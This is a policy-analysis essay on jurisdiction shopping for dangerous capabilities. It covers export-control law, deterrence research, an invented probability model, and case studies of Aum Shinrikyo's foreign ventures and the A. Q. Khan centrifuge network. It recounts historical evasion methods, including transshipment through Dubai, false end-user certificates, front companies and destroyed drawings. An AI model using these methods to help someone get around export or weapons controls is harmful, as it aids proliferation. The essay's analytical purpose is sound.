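# Jurisdiction shopping for dangerous capabilities and the limits of national restrictions

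## What jurisdiction shopping is and how an actor chooses a country

In 2014 Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian, pleaded guilty in a United States court to transshipping aluminium tubes to Iran through Malaysia. Such tubes can be used in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. American law put them under export control, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge leave a country. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, mentions the case and explains that routing goods through a third country hides the real buyer from the manufacturer, licensing officials and intelligence services.

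Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to buy, work, incorporate or release something because the law there, or its enforcement, is weaker. It is one form of regulatory arbitrage, which means profiting from differences between countries' rules. Much regulatory arbitrage is legal, such as when a shipowner picks a foreign flag to save on tax. Governments worry about cases that involve a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to cause large-scale harm through a weapon, a pathogen, an intrusion tool or an AI system.

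Most ingredients of such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Governments therefore tend to license them case by case instead of banning them, and their licensing rules differ. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that states must regulate trade in military and dual-use items but keep the right to decide what their own controls contain. Those decisions reflect foreign policy and economic interests as well as the wish to stop proliferation. Uneven rules are therefore normal and would probably persist even if every government acted in good faith.

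An actor can move several parts of an operation to another country. It can buy from a seller in a country that does not list the item. It can have the work done abroad, as when the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The company's registration is often the easiest part to move, since it takes little more than a form and an address, and sometimes the company is not registered at all. Leaked American diplomatic cables on Iranian procurement named ten companies in Malaysia, but Salisbury found only seven of them in the Malaysian company register.

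An actor can change the route of the goods without moving the buyer or seller, usually by transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to the final buyer. Customs law can make this easy. Goods that move from ship to ship in a port, or sit briefly in a free-trade-zone warehouse, may never enter the country in the legal sense, and they are typically subject to lighter licensing rules.

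Remote access to a service requires no physical shipment, so someone who cannot import restricted AI chips may instead rent compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) from a data centre abroad. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the spyware trade with access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both, the seller has to find out who is really behind an account, which customs inspection cannot reveal. Open-weight models are even harder to restrict, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and once a model is released in one country, no other country can recall it.

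### On what grounds a state claims jurisdiction

Anyone choosing a country has to consider both a state's power to make a rule that covers the conduct and its separate power to enforce that rule by arrest, search or seizure. International law lets states make rules for conduct abroad fairly freely, but strictly limits their power to enforce those rules there.

In *International jurisdiction law*, Ryngaert sets out the grounds for rule-making that states accept in practice. The basic ground is territory. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including, usually, a cross-border crime if one element of the offence took place there. Nationality lets a state regulate its citizens, and companies incorporated under its law, wherever they operate. A state may also legislate against foreign conduct that threatens its security, offences against its nationals, and a few crimes condemned worldwide.

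A state can stretch the territorial principle by claiming jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has effects at home. Competition authorities used this ground to reach foreign cartels that raised prices for domestic consumers, and American and European regulators clashed over it for much of the later twentieth century. American courts have claimed jurisdiction on very thin territorial links, in a foreign bribery case because emails ran through a server in the United States, and in a sanctions case because dollars cleared through an American bank. Ryngaert finds this problematic, since people abroad may be unable to foresee that a distant state's law covers them. A smuggler who takes goods out of American territory may still fall under American jurisdiction if the payment passes through New York.

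A state can use nationality as a basis for prosecuting a citizen who goes abroad to do what home law forbids. But most states limit this to serious offences or require double criminality, which means the act must be a crime in both countries. That requirement is a serious weakness here, since the shopper chose the other country precisely because the act is not a crime there, or only a minor one.

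Some states go further and write extraterritorial rules, which apply national law to conduct or persons abroad. Cremean (2026) identifies two in American export law: catch-all controls, which can require a licence for unlisted goods when the end use is suspect, and the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Kamminga (2020) writes in *Extraterritoriality* that claims of extraterritorial jurisdiction are becoming more common, partly because travel, migration and multinational business have increased.

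A state can generally enforce its laws only on its own territory, so it cannot enforce a rule about conduct abroad unless the other state helps or the offender comes within reach. For example, American prosecutors in 2011 indicted David Levick, whom newspapers described as an Australian accused of exporting goods to Iran. Australia did not extradite him, and the United States declared him a fugitive in 2012.

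American officials described Karl Lee, a trader in China, as a principal supplier of Iran's missile programme. The United States sanctioned him repeatedly, seized $7 million of his assets and in 2014 offered $5 million for his capture. *What Drives the Middlemen* (Salisbury, 2017) reported that he was still active in China in 2017. The United States could seize assets within its reach, but it could not capture him in China.

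Help from the other state depends on more than its laws. Allen (2025) argues that gaps between American and allied controls on AI and semiconductor technology are due partly to the allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act, not just to missing legal powers. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends that the United States update its bilateral legal assistance treaties, under which states help with each other's investigations, so that their definitions fit current ideas of jurisdiction over exports. This would mainly help with partners that already want to cooperate.

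The law of jurisdiction itself also has a gap. Ryngaert (2014) explains in *Jurisdiction* that this law developed to stop states' rules from colliding, by allocating each matter to a state with a proper connection to it. It was never concerned with too little regulation, so it was not designed to deal with an actor who finds a country with no rule at all.

### The choice as a comparison of costs

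An actor who wants a capability can try to get it at home or somewhere else, and each option has a price. Part of the price is ordinary cost, such as equipment, wages and shipping. The rest is the expected penalty: the chance of punishment multiplied by how much the punishment would hurt. Moving has a cost too. The actor moves when

moving cost + cost abroad + expected penalty abroad < cost at home + expected penalty at home.

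An actor gives up only when the drawbacks of every option, including staying in its home country, outweigh the capability's value to it. This reasoning adds a choice of place to Gary Becker's economic theory of crime (1968).

A stricter rule at home makes a capability harder to get there, which can lead an actor to move abroad long before they would give up. The result is displacement, in which a restriction moves an activity elsewhere instead of stopping it. Whether the actor gives up depends on the difficulty of the easiest option left anywhere in the world and on how much the actor wants the capability. Casual or poorly funded actors may well drop out after one country tightens its rules, because the capability was worth only slightly more to them than the effort and expense of getting it at home. A state weapons programme will usually accept the extra effort and expense of going abroad.

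The difficulty of moving to another country deserves more attention than it generally gets. An actor has to find trustworthy people, skilled workers, responsive suppliers and banks that will process the payments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the conventional explanation that Iranian buyers used Malaysia because it largely lacked transshipment controls and was therefore "an ideal choice". Salisbury examined three networks that used Malaysia and concluded that a country's level of development and the network's personal connections often matter as much as lax rules.

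These accounts conflict less than they seem to. NTI itself says that Malaysia was far from alone, and that governments across Southeast Asia met demands for stronger controls with resistance or lukewarm interest. If many countries were lax, laxness can explain why a network avoided strict countries but not why it picked Malaysia over its neighbours. Connections and industrial capacity are plausible reasons for that choice.

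A count by Ian Stewart and Nick Gillard, which Salisbury cites, supports the same conclusion. Of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement, they placed 38 in China and 13 in the United Arab Emirates, but also six in the United States, five in Austria and four in Spain. Malaysia had three, plus two that it shared with Singapore. Buyers evidently went to strict countries as well, presumably because the goods were there. The count probably understates how much passed through lax countries, because it covers only known cases and countries that investigate discover more of them.

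### Certainty against severity

Doubling either the chance of punishment or the sentence would, on paper, double the expected penalty, but research on crime suggests that the two are not equivalent. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

Among the studies he relies on, Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. They found arrest rates about 20% lower in that group than in a comparable one, but the cost of the imprisonment likely far exceeded the benefit. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia. Hjalmarsson studied young men reaching the age at which adult courts take over. They noticed that jail had become more likely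 (by about five percentage points for car theft), yet she found no convincing change in their behaviour. By contrast, a randomised trial by Weisburd and colleagues on unpaid court fines found that the prospect of a short but highly likely spell in jail was a powerful reason to pay.

Nagin interprets these results to mean that introducing a modest penalty deters people, while lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence and perhaps none. Being caught must still lead to some penalty. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, although Nagin is more doubtful about speed, which few researchers have measured. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls certainty "vastly more powerful" than punishment, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so adds no independent evidence.

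All this concerns theft, guns and unpaid fines inside one legal system, so applying it to international trade in weapons technology is an argument by analogy. The analogy looks reasonable, and if anything the problem is worse across borders. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities, starting with the probability of arrest and then of conviction given arrest. An illicit deal that spans several countries adds links, because a foreign authority has to notice the deal, have a law that covers it, care enough to act, and hand over evidence or a suspect. A country with severe penalties on paper can still attract smugglers if one of these links nearly always fails.

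Project Alpha's *Countries that have prosecuted WMD export control violators* (2015) notes that many states have enacted export controls but have not necessarily prosecuted anyone under them. Project Alpha, based at King's College London, also rightly warns against judging a system by its number of prosecutions, since a country with few cases may have few violations or may not be looking for them.

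In his 2017 essay, Salisbury applies the criminology to the middlemen in this trade and is sceptical that export controls deter them. He observes that officials like to cite long sentences, but political and legal obstacles make prosecution uncertain even in countries with a better record. He also doubts that middlemen fully weigh the risks against the rewards. Alex Cheng, a supplier to Iran's nuclear programme, took part in deals worth $2 million that earned 13 people $450,000 in profit over five years, or roughly $7,000 a year each if split evenly. Cheng was sentenced to nine years in prison, so he either thought he was very unlikely to be caught or never compared the likely punishment with the profit.

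Salisbury reports that penalties may also fail to deter a middleman who sees the risk, because he may charge a higher commission to cover it. The penalty then works like a tax on the buyer. It might stop a poor buyer, but a government that wants missiles will pay, and the higher commission may even draw new middlemen into the business.

### An invented example with twenty countries

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an actor needs only one country to let it buy a restricted item, and it tries 20 in turn. Each country refuses with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the actor succeeds about 64% of the time even though each country is 95% reliable.

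Now suppose that each refusal also carries a 20% chance of a report that ends the attempt, for instance because an official warns other governments and the police arrest the buyer. The probability that a country refuses the actor and the actor can still try the next one is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Its chance of success is 0.05 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76¹⁹), or about 21%, even though no country is more likely to refuse than before. The table adds variations, in which the actor tries countries in random order unless it knows where to go.

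| Invented situation | Success if refusals have no consequence | Success if each refusal has a 20% chance of ending the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, each refusing independently with probability 0.95 | 64% | 21% |
| The same, but one country now always refuses | 62% | 20% |
| 100 countries instead of 20 | 99% | 21% |
| One country always agrees, 19 always refuse, and the actor does not know which is which | 100% | 25% |
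| The same, and the actor knows the lax country | 100% | 100% |
| All 20 countries follow one common decision, with a 95% chance of refusal | 5% | 5% |

A perfect ban in one country lowers the actor's success rate from 64% to 62%. Reports lower it far more, and with them, having 100 countries to try is hardly better for the actor than having 20. But reporting works only on an actor that has to search. If the actor already knows the one lax country, it goes there directly and avoids the 19 that would refuse it. This is why old business contacts are valuable, which fits Salisbury's finding about personal connections.

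Real refusals are related rather than independent, because governments copy one another's control lists, share intelligence and respond to the same diplomatic pressure. The average refusal rate is 95% in every row but the second, yet success without reports ranges from 5% to 100%, depending entirely on how the refusals are related. Independence also implies that an actor learns nothing between attempts. In practice, a refusal may teach it which words on the order form raised suspicion, and it will leave them out of the next application. Average compliance, however high, is therefore a poor guide to the risk. It would be more useful to know whether a reliably lax country exists, whether the actor can find it, and whether anyone passes on the news of a refusal.

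### Two claims and the case against them

A unilateral restriction is a ban, licence rule or duty that one country imposes without matching rules elsewhere. A common claim in debates about dangerous technology is that such restrictions have limited effect when other countries do not follow. The cost comparison explains why, and the fall from 64% to 62% is the clearest example. The Atlantic Council asserts that something similar has happened with spyware, with vendors relocating when one jurisdiction tightens its controls.

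A further claim is that helping other countries build controls and norms achieves more than prohibition. Capacity building means helping a state acquire the laws, staff, equipment and training it needs to control dangerous activity. A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. In the invented example, such help could lead a lax country to start refusing, or lead countries to report refusals.

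A country that builds export controls is creating its own prohibitions, so the contrast with prohibition is not sharp. In *Calling All Actors*, Hobbs and Young (2015) propose combining punishments, incentives and new normative standards to remedy illicit nuclear supply. The sensible version of the claim is therefore about where further effort should go once the leading countries have bans.

The best reply to both claims is that a single country's restriction can work even if no other country copies it at first. It can delay an actor, which gives police, inspectors or diplomats time to act, and it can raise costs enough to stop actors with little money. The cost comparison can account for both effects. The 20-country example leaves them out because it assumes that trying another country takes no time and costs nothing, so it understates how well national rules can work.

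The first claim is weakest when a restriction denies access to a chokepoint, an input that so few suppliers make that the countries hosting them can deny it to others. Some equipment for making advanced chips is an example. The actor then has two or three sellers to choose from instead of 20, or perhaps only one, and a refusal by that one makes every option harder at once.

Finally, one country's rule can spread to others by example or through access to its market. Ryngaert's chapter on international jurisdiction law describes how the European Union requires foreign companies that want access to its market to follow its data protection rules, which in effect became a global standard. A country can also pressure others to adopt its rules. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*, a commentary on Malaysian trade policy, reports that Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that requires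 it to mirror American export controls in exchange for protection of its semiconductor industry.

If rules spread in this way, a restriction that begins as unilateral may not remain so, and the first claim's condition that other countries do not follow would no longer hold. The Malaysian agreement leaves open whether a government that accepts a rule under trade pressure will staff its customs posts and prosecute violations. Allen raises the same problem of capacity and willingness about America's closest allies.

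## Aum Shinrikyo: a weapons programme spread over several countries

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The first attack killed seven people, by the count at the time. Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the toll of the second at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The sect's founder, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga school in the 1980s and later preached that the world was about to end. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan, many more in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets.

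Aum did most of its weapons work in Japan, even though a group without a state's arsenals, laboratories or diplomats might have been expected to depend heavily on countries with weak rules. It also went abroad often, at great expense.

The fullest official account of Aum's foreign activities is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The subcommittee's staff used Australian police files, subpoenaed records and their own interviews, and they usually separated what they had confirmed from what newspapers alleged. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led that project for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, summarises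 its findings on biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and notes that some interviewees were on death row. Prisoners' memories of events some two decades old are imperfect evidence, but apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before.

### What the sect sought abroad

The sect sought military hardware in Russia. It began work there in 1991, and the Russian Justice Ministry registered it as a religious organisation in June 1992. A committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, later put its Russian following at 35,000. Asahara gave his lieutenants ministerial titles, and his "construction minister", Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995, spending a total of 180 days there.

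The Senate staff confirmed that Hayakawa helped to buy a Soviet-made helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994. Bleek also lists Kalashnikov rifles and equipment for making copies of them in Japan. The evidence for other dealings is weaker. Hayakawa's papers included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead, with several figures, but the staff could not tell whether anyone had ever offered him one. They confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to the sect, but not that the employee had passed anything on. Newspapers alleged that the secretary of Russia's Security Council had taken somewhere between $500,000 and $100 million from the sect, a range so wide that it suggests rumour more than knowledge. He admitted meeting its members and said that they had duped him.

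Russian regulators tried to act before the Tokyo attack. According to Russian newspapers, the Justice Ministry annulled the sect's registration on procedural grounds in July 1994, but a few weeks later the sect found a more accommodating office in the same country when the city of Moscow's justice department registered it under another name. The sect also asked for recognition in Ukraine, where the government ignored the request, and in Belarus, where officials in the capital turned it down and barred it from the radio. Neither refusal hurt the sect much while it could still operate in Moscow.

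The sect wanted uranium and privacy in Western Australia. Hayakawa and two companions toured remote farms there in April 1993 and chose Banjawarn, a sheep station of 500,000 acres in an area with a known uranium deposit. After the owner refused a cash offer, the sect set up two Australian companies, with Asahara and an Australian follower as directors, and bought the station through one of the companies for about $400,000. It also acquired eight mining leases.

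Australian officials were reasonably vigilant. When Asahara landed in Perth that September with 24 followers and a lot of excess baggage, customs officers searched the whole party and seized chemicals, some in containers marked as hand soap. Two members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft, and a court fined them about $1,750 each. In October the immigration department, acting on police information, refused visas to Asahara and 16 others. He protested to the minister, saying that he was blind and needed two aides and 17 bodyguards to travel.

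The site stayed open despite this. The sect had its estate agent and its geologist, both Australian citizens, buy replacement chemicals from local wholesalers for cash. Two other members obtained visas and stayed until April 1994. The Senate staff concluded that the sect tested sarin on sheep at Banjawarn, and Australia's justice minister reported residue in and near a group of about 29 dead animals. Customs had caught the sect with chemicals, but the offence that reached court was about air safety, and the fine was insignificant for a group this rich.

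The uranium plan failed. Vice's *Did a Japanese Cult Detonate a Nuclear Bomb in the Australian Desert?*, which covers a rumour that does not hold up, reports that Australian police found no evidence of uranium mining at the station. The sect sold the property in July 1994, soon after the Matsumoto attack, for about $165,000 less than it had paid.

The sect also made purchases in the United States. It incorporated in New York in 1987 as a non-profit organisation, officially to sell books and recruit followers. It sold fewer than 100 books a year there and had a few dozen active members, but its ledger recorded payments to laser and technology companies.

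Some American sellers turned Aum away or stalled. In August 1993 Zygo, a Connecticut firm, quoted about $103,000 for a laser measuring system with military uses, but it then grew suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale fell through. A Californian laser maker spent part of March 1995 trying without success to learn why the sect wanted a $450,000 welding machine. Other companies asked fewer questions. One sold the sect chemistry software after only a phone call and an order form, and another shipped sample gas masks to Japan without the required State Department licence. Two days after the subway attack, a Californian export agent recalled a consignment that included more masks because a contact in Japan had phoned to warn that the customer was killing people.

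American export controls did little to hinder Aum because they mostly targeted countries. One software package that the sect was trying out could not be exported freely to China but could be to Japan, and the Senate staff pointed out that such restrictions do not affect dangerous groups inside friendly countries. Aum could give an address in Tokyo, while the Iranian buyers whom Salisbury studied needed to use Malaysia to hide the real destination.

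The Zaire venture is the least clear of the four. The Senate staff list an October 1992 "medical mission" there to obtain a sample of the Ebola virus, but do not report that it brought one back. The trip probably produced nothing of use. Bleek writes that the sect dabbled with various biological agents but seriously tried to obtain and spread only two, botulinum toxin and anthrax.

The sect's foreign purchases may have been larger than anyone has established. Japanese newspapers, citing police, reported that it sent about $25 million to Taiwan, where it had set up a purchasing company. The money was supposedly for computer parts, but the sect's bills for such parts came to about $1 million.

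Still, the known foreign ventures contributed little to the killing, with the serious exception of the testing ground in Australia. The helicopter played no part in either attack, and the sect never received the lasers. The sect mostly went abroad for things that Japan did not have, such as surplus Soviet equipment, uranium ore and half a million acres of empty land, rather than for weaker laws.

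### Japan as the haven

The sect obtained legal protection in Japan itself. In August 1989 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government registered it as a religious corporation, after a campaign in which members picketed the responsible office. Registration brought large tax breaks and what the Senate staff called "de facto immunity" from official oversight. Japan's post-war law on religious corporations, written in reaction to the imperial government's treatment of religious groups, kept officials from investigating a group's religious activities or doctrine. Officials interpreted this restriction as covering almost everything such a group did, including its businesses.

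The sect's net worth grew from about $4.3 million at registration to more than $1 billion six years later. Japanese experts told the staff that registration was the turning point. The timing alone does not prove that, although the tax exemption must have helped.

The law allowed police to investigate a religious group for criminal acts, but officials and experts in Japan said this was difficult if not impossible in practice, partly because of the law itself and partly because the government was reluctant to investigate religions at all.

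The consequences appeared quickly. In November 1989, three months after registration, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to the sect, together with his wife and their one-year-old son. Members confessed only after the subway attack, more than five years later. In 1993 neighbours of a building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell while the sect was trying to spread anthrax from it. Police collected samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In July 1994, less than two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, a strange odour spread around the sect's rural compound. The police did not pursue the matter after the sect refused to let them in. Suspicion for the Matsumoto deaths had meanwhile fallen on a local man who kept chemicals at home.

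Japanese law also had a gap. The Diet banned the production, import, possession and use of sarin only in April 1995, as The Independent reported in *Japanese shaken by new gas attack*. Without a ban on possession, which lets police act before an attack, officers who suspected a sarin plant needed some other offence to justify a search.

Other offences were easy to find, though. Families had accused the sect of kidnapping and assault since 1989. Once the police decided to act, they did so without waiting for a sarin law. According to the same newspaper report, they were holding most of the roughly 90 members then in custody on minor charges. They could presumably have used similar charges a year earlier.

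An episode from 1990 supports the view that enforcement mattered more than the wording of the law. That autumn police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on it. According to a senior member whose account Bleek relates, the sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It revived the biological work only in 1992. The account rests largely on one man's memory, but if it is right, a routine fraud case interrupted a weapons programme because the leaders expected a raid, even though no specific statute yet prohibited the chemical work. This is consistent with Nagin's work on the certainty of punishment.

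It is unclear whether firmer policing would have pushed the programme abroad. By the earlier cost comparison, the sect had little reason to move while its costs and expected penalty were low at home. When it took fright in 1990, it dismantled its plants rather than relocating them, but at the time it had no Russian branch or Australian land. By 1994 it had both, so moving would have been more feasible. It would still have had to move its chemists and a large plant abroad, and officials in Australia, at least, were already watching it.

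### Why more people did not die

In Tokyo the sect made a mistake in preparing the sarin and used a poor method of releasing it. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that without these failures tens of thousands of people could easily have died. That figure is a guess, but nobody seriously disputes that the sect's mistakes saved lives.

The biological programme failed completely. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and he expects that later obstacles would have stopped it anyway. He blames the sect's bungling as much as the difficulty of the work, so a more careful group might get further.

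No law prevented the attacks, but fear of the police hindered the sect's weapons programme. The sect lost its facilities in 1990 because of this fear. After an odour brought officers to the compound in July 1994, it apparently destroyed the equipment it had used in Matsumoto, and the Senate staff thought this loss may have affected how it attacked in Tokyo. It also decided against ordering anthrax from the collections that supply laboratories, because someone might trace the order. The sect's technical failures were therefore partly the result of having to hide, although the police rarely investigated it.

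Enforcement that came late also risked provoking an attack. The Japanese police had evidence that the leaders planned the subway attack after learning of an imminent search for a kidnapped notary, hoping to disrupt it. The threat of a raid in 1990 had led the same people to dismantle their plants, but by 1995 they had a weapon to use.

### What Japan and other countries changed

Between late March and early September 1995, police carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 followers, including almost the entire leadership. The sarin ban became law as the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995). A separate law, the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), applies the Chemical Weapons Convention in Japan.

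The government also removed the sect's legal protection. It revoked the sect's recognition as a religious organisation in October 1995, according to the US State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000). The ruling coalition then pushed through the lower house a bill to supervise all religious organisations more closely, over strong opposition, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan Lower House Passes Bill to Regulate Religions*. But in 1997 a government panel declined to outlaw the sect under the Anti-Subversive Law.

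Parliament chose surveillance instead in 1999. One law required a group under surveillance to report every three months and let the Justice Ministry inspect its premises, and another made its assets easier to seize (Associated Press, *Japan OKs laws to restrain cults*). The Public Security Intelligence Agency was still monitoring Aum's successor groups when it published *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022). The surveillance law covers groups that have committed mass murder, so it could not have justified watching Aum before its crimes came to light. The two chemical weapons laws could have given police grounds to search Aum's plants, if anyone had been willing to use them.

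A Russian court banned the sect's activities after the subway attack. Journalists and parents of members complained that the authorities closed only one of its seven Moscow centres immediately, and that members had emptied the others by the time officials arrived. In the United States, a senior law enforcement official told the Senate staff that before the attack "they weren't on our radar screen", although the sect had been in New York for eight years and had been convicted in Perth. The staff recommended doing more to make companies aware of suspicious buyers, with Zygo as the model.

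Reader's *Globally Aum* argues that the sect has had a greater global impact than any other modern Japanese religious movement, mainly on security policy. In 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 obliged every state to criminalise weapons programmes of this kind by non-state groups.

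## The Khan nuclear network: parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai

Aum Shinrikyo did most of its weapons work in one country. The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, divided its largest order among workshops in several countries and sent most of the goods through Dubai. The usual explanation, that the network looked for weak export controls, accounts well for its use of Dubai but less well for its choice of workshops.

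A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction from the heavier isotope that makes up nearly all natural uranium. A plant with thousands of centrifuges can enrich uranium slightly for reactor fuel or much further for a bomb.

### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands, where in 1972 he joined a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited the Dutch enrichment plant many times without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs that he was translating. India tested a nuclear device that May, and by September Khan had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He left for Pakistan in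 December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Pakistan had begun buying from Urenco's suppliers a few months earlier, through a physicist at its embassy in Belgium. With Khan's list it bought more, often from Dutch companies he knew, and in 1978 it enriched uranium for the first time. The United States cut off aid the next year over the enrichment plant, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan too much to impose meaningful sanctions.

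In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly started ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also moving to a better centrifuge, which left him with surplus parts for the old one. He could sell the surplus through the same middlemen who had helped him buy parts. Western intelligence services apparently missed his move from buying to selling because they assumed he was still working only for Pakistan.

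One of these middlemen was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan whose family ran a trading company in Dubai. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that Tahir took over the business in 1985 and met Khan after winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. He later became the chief organiser of the network's sales. The police report's account of who knew what needs some caution, because much of it rests on Tahir's statements and the Malaysian authorities had an interest in showing that Malaysia had broken no rules.

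Exporters had already used Dubai to relabel nuclear shipments. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz, who ran an American research group on nuclear exports, listed earlier cases in their New York Times opinion article *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (2004). In 1982 a German exporter sent 70 tons of heavy water, which some reactors need, from China to Dubai, where the shipping labels were changed. From there, 60 tons went to India and the rest to Argentina. Dubai's customs agency advertised that traders could move goods through "without any hassles", and Milhollin and Motz counted 264 Iranian firms in the free trade zone beside the city's main port.

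Iran was Khan's first major customer. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, say it first received centrifuge assistance in 1987. In the mid-1990s the network supplied about 500 centrifuges of the older type, which could have produced roughly a quarter of the material needed for one bomb each year. Tahir told the police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai on an Iranian merchant ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in local currency, delivered in two briefcases to an apartment Khan used in Dubai.

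The network also approached Iraq in 1990, promising a bomb design and a supply route through Dubai. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors that they had received nothing.

The dealings with North Korea are much less clear. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), also by Salisbury, puts the probable sale at around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Khan visited North Korea, which was helping him with a missile, at least 13 times. Many suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for missile technology, but Laufer found no hard evidence of a direct exchange.

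### The Libyan order

Libya wanted far more than Pakistan's discarded equipment. According to Tahir, Libyan representatives first met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 and held later meetings in Casablanca and Dubai. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of the older model and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of the newer model as samples and ordered parts for 10,000 more.

Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough material for about ten weapons a year. The network also gave Libya documents for a Chinese warhead design. The CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million, but when American officials confronted the Libyans with that figure, the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million.

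The network needed outside manufacturers for an order of this size. Investigators in Libya found evidence of about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the kind of part it could make. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from components imported from Europe and elsewhere. A South African company, Tradefin, built the system for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, that system was designed for an array of 1,000 centrifuges. Most of the equipment for a workshop in Libya, where Libyans would make replacement parts, came from or through Spain and Italy.

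The Malaysian share of the work went to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of an oil-services group. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and made stationary aluminium parts. Albright and Hinderstein give its share as 15% of all the components destined for Libya. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, which reports an earlier study by their institute, gives the share covered by the contract as "up to about 15 per cent", so SCOPE may have delivered less. Although SCOPE was the best-known factory in the affair, it made only a small fraction of the order.

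Sources also disagree about how much SCOPE earned. Laufer gives $13 million, while the police give 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time. The matching number suggests that someone confused the currencies. The police figure seems more likely to be right because the police had access to the company's records.

SCOPE's managers said they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tahir had placed a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory. Tinner's father had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner took back the drawings whenever workers finished a component, and he erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file.

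The factory shipped the parts to a Dubai trading company in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The network usually sent goods to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a document stating who will use the goods, and repackaged them there for Libya. This routing protected the manufacturer as well as the buyer. Malaysian police found papers showing that SCOPE had exported to Dubai, but none showing exports to Libya. Milhollin and Motz called this "automatic deniability" and expected the network's European suppliers to offer the same defence.

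The CIA had infiltrated the factory by the time the fourth consignment left. According to the reporters Sanger and Bonner, American satellites tracked five containers to Dubai, where they were labelled "used machinery" and loaded onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The Mail & Guardian reported that intelligence agents then persuaded the owners to divert the ship to Taranto in southern Italy. On 4 October 2003, by one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

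### Did weak export controls attract the network?

The 2007 testimony *Nuclear Black Markets* gives the usual explanation, that Khan succeeded by "always seeking businessmen eager to make money and countries with weak export controls". The Libyan order is a partial test of this explanation because the network used several countries with different rules to supply it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary group of exporting states that agree on common controls for nuclear goods, so membership is a rough sign that a country has rules on paper.

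| Place | Part in the Libyan order | In the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts | No |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Yes |
| South Africa | Gas-handling system | Yes |
| Spain and Italy | Equipment for a workshop in Libya | Yes |
| Dubai, United Arab Emirates | Repackaging and forwarding | No |
| Pakistan | Designs and sample centrifuges | No |

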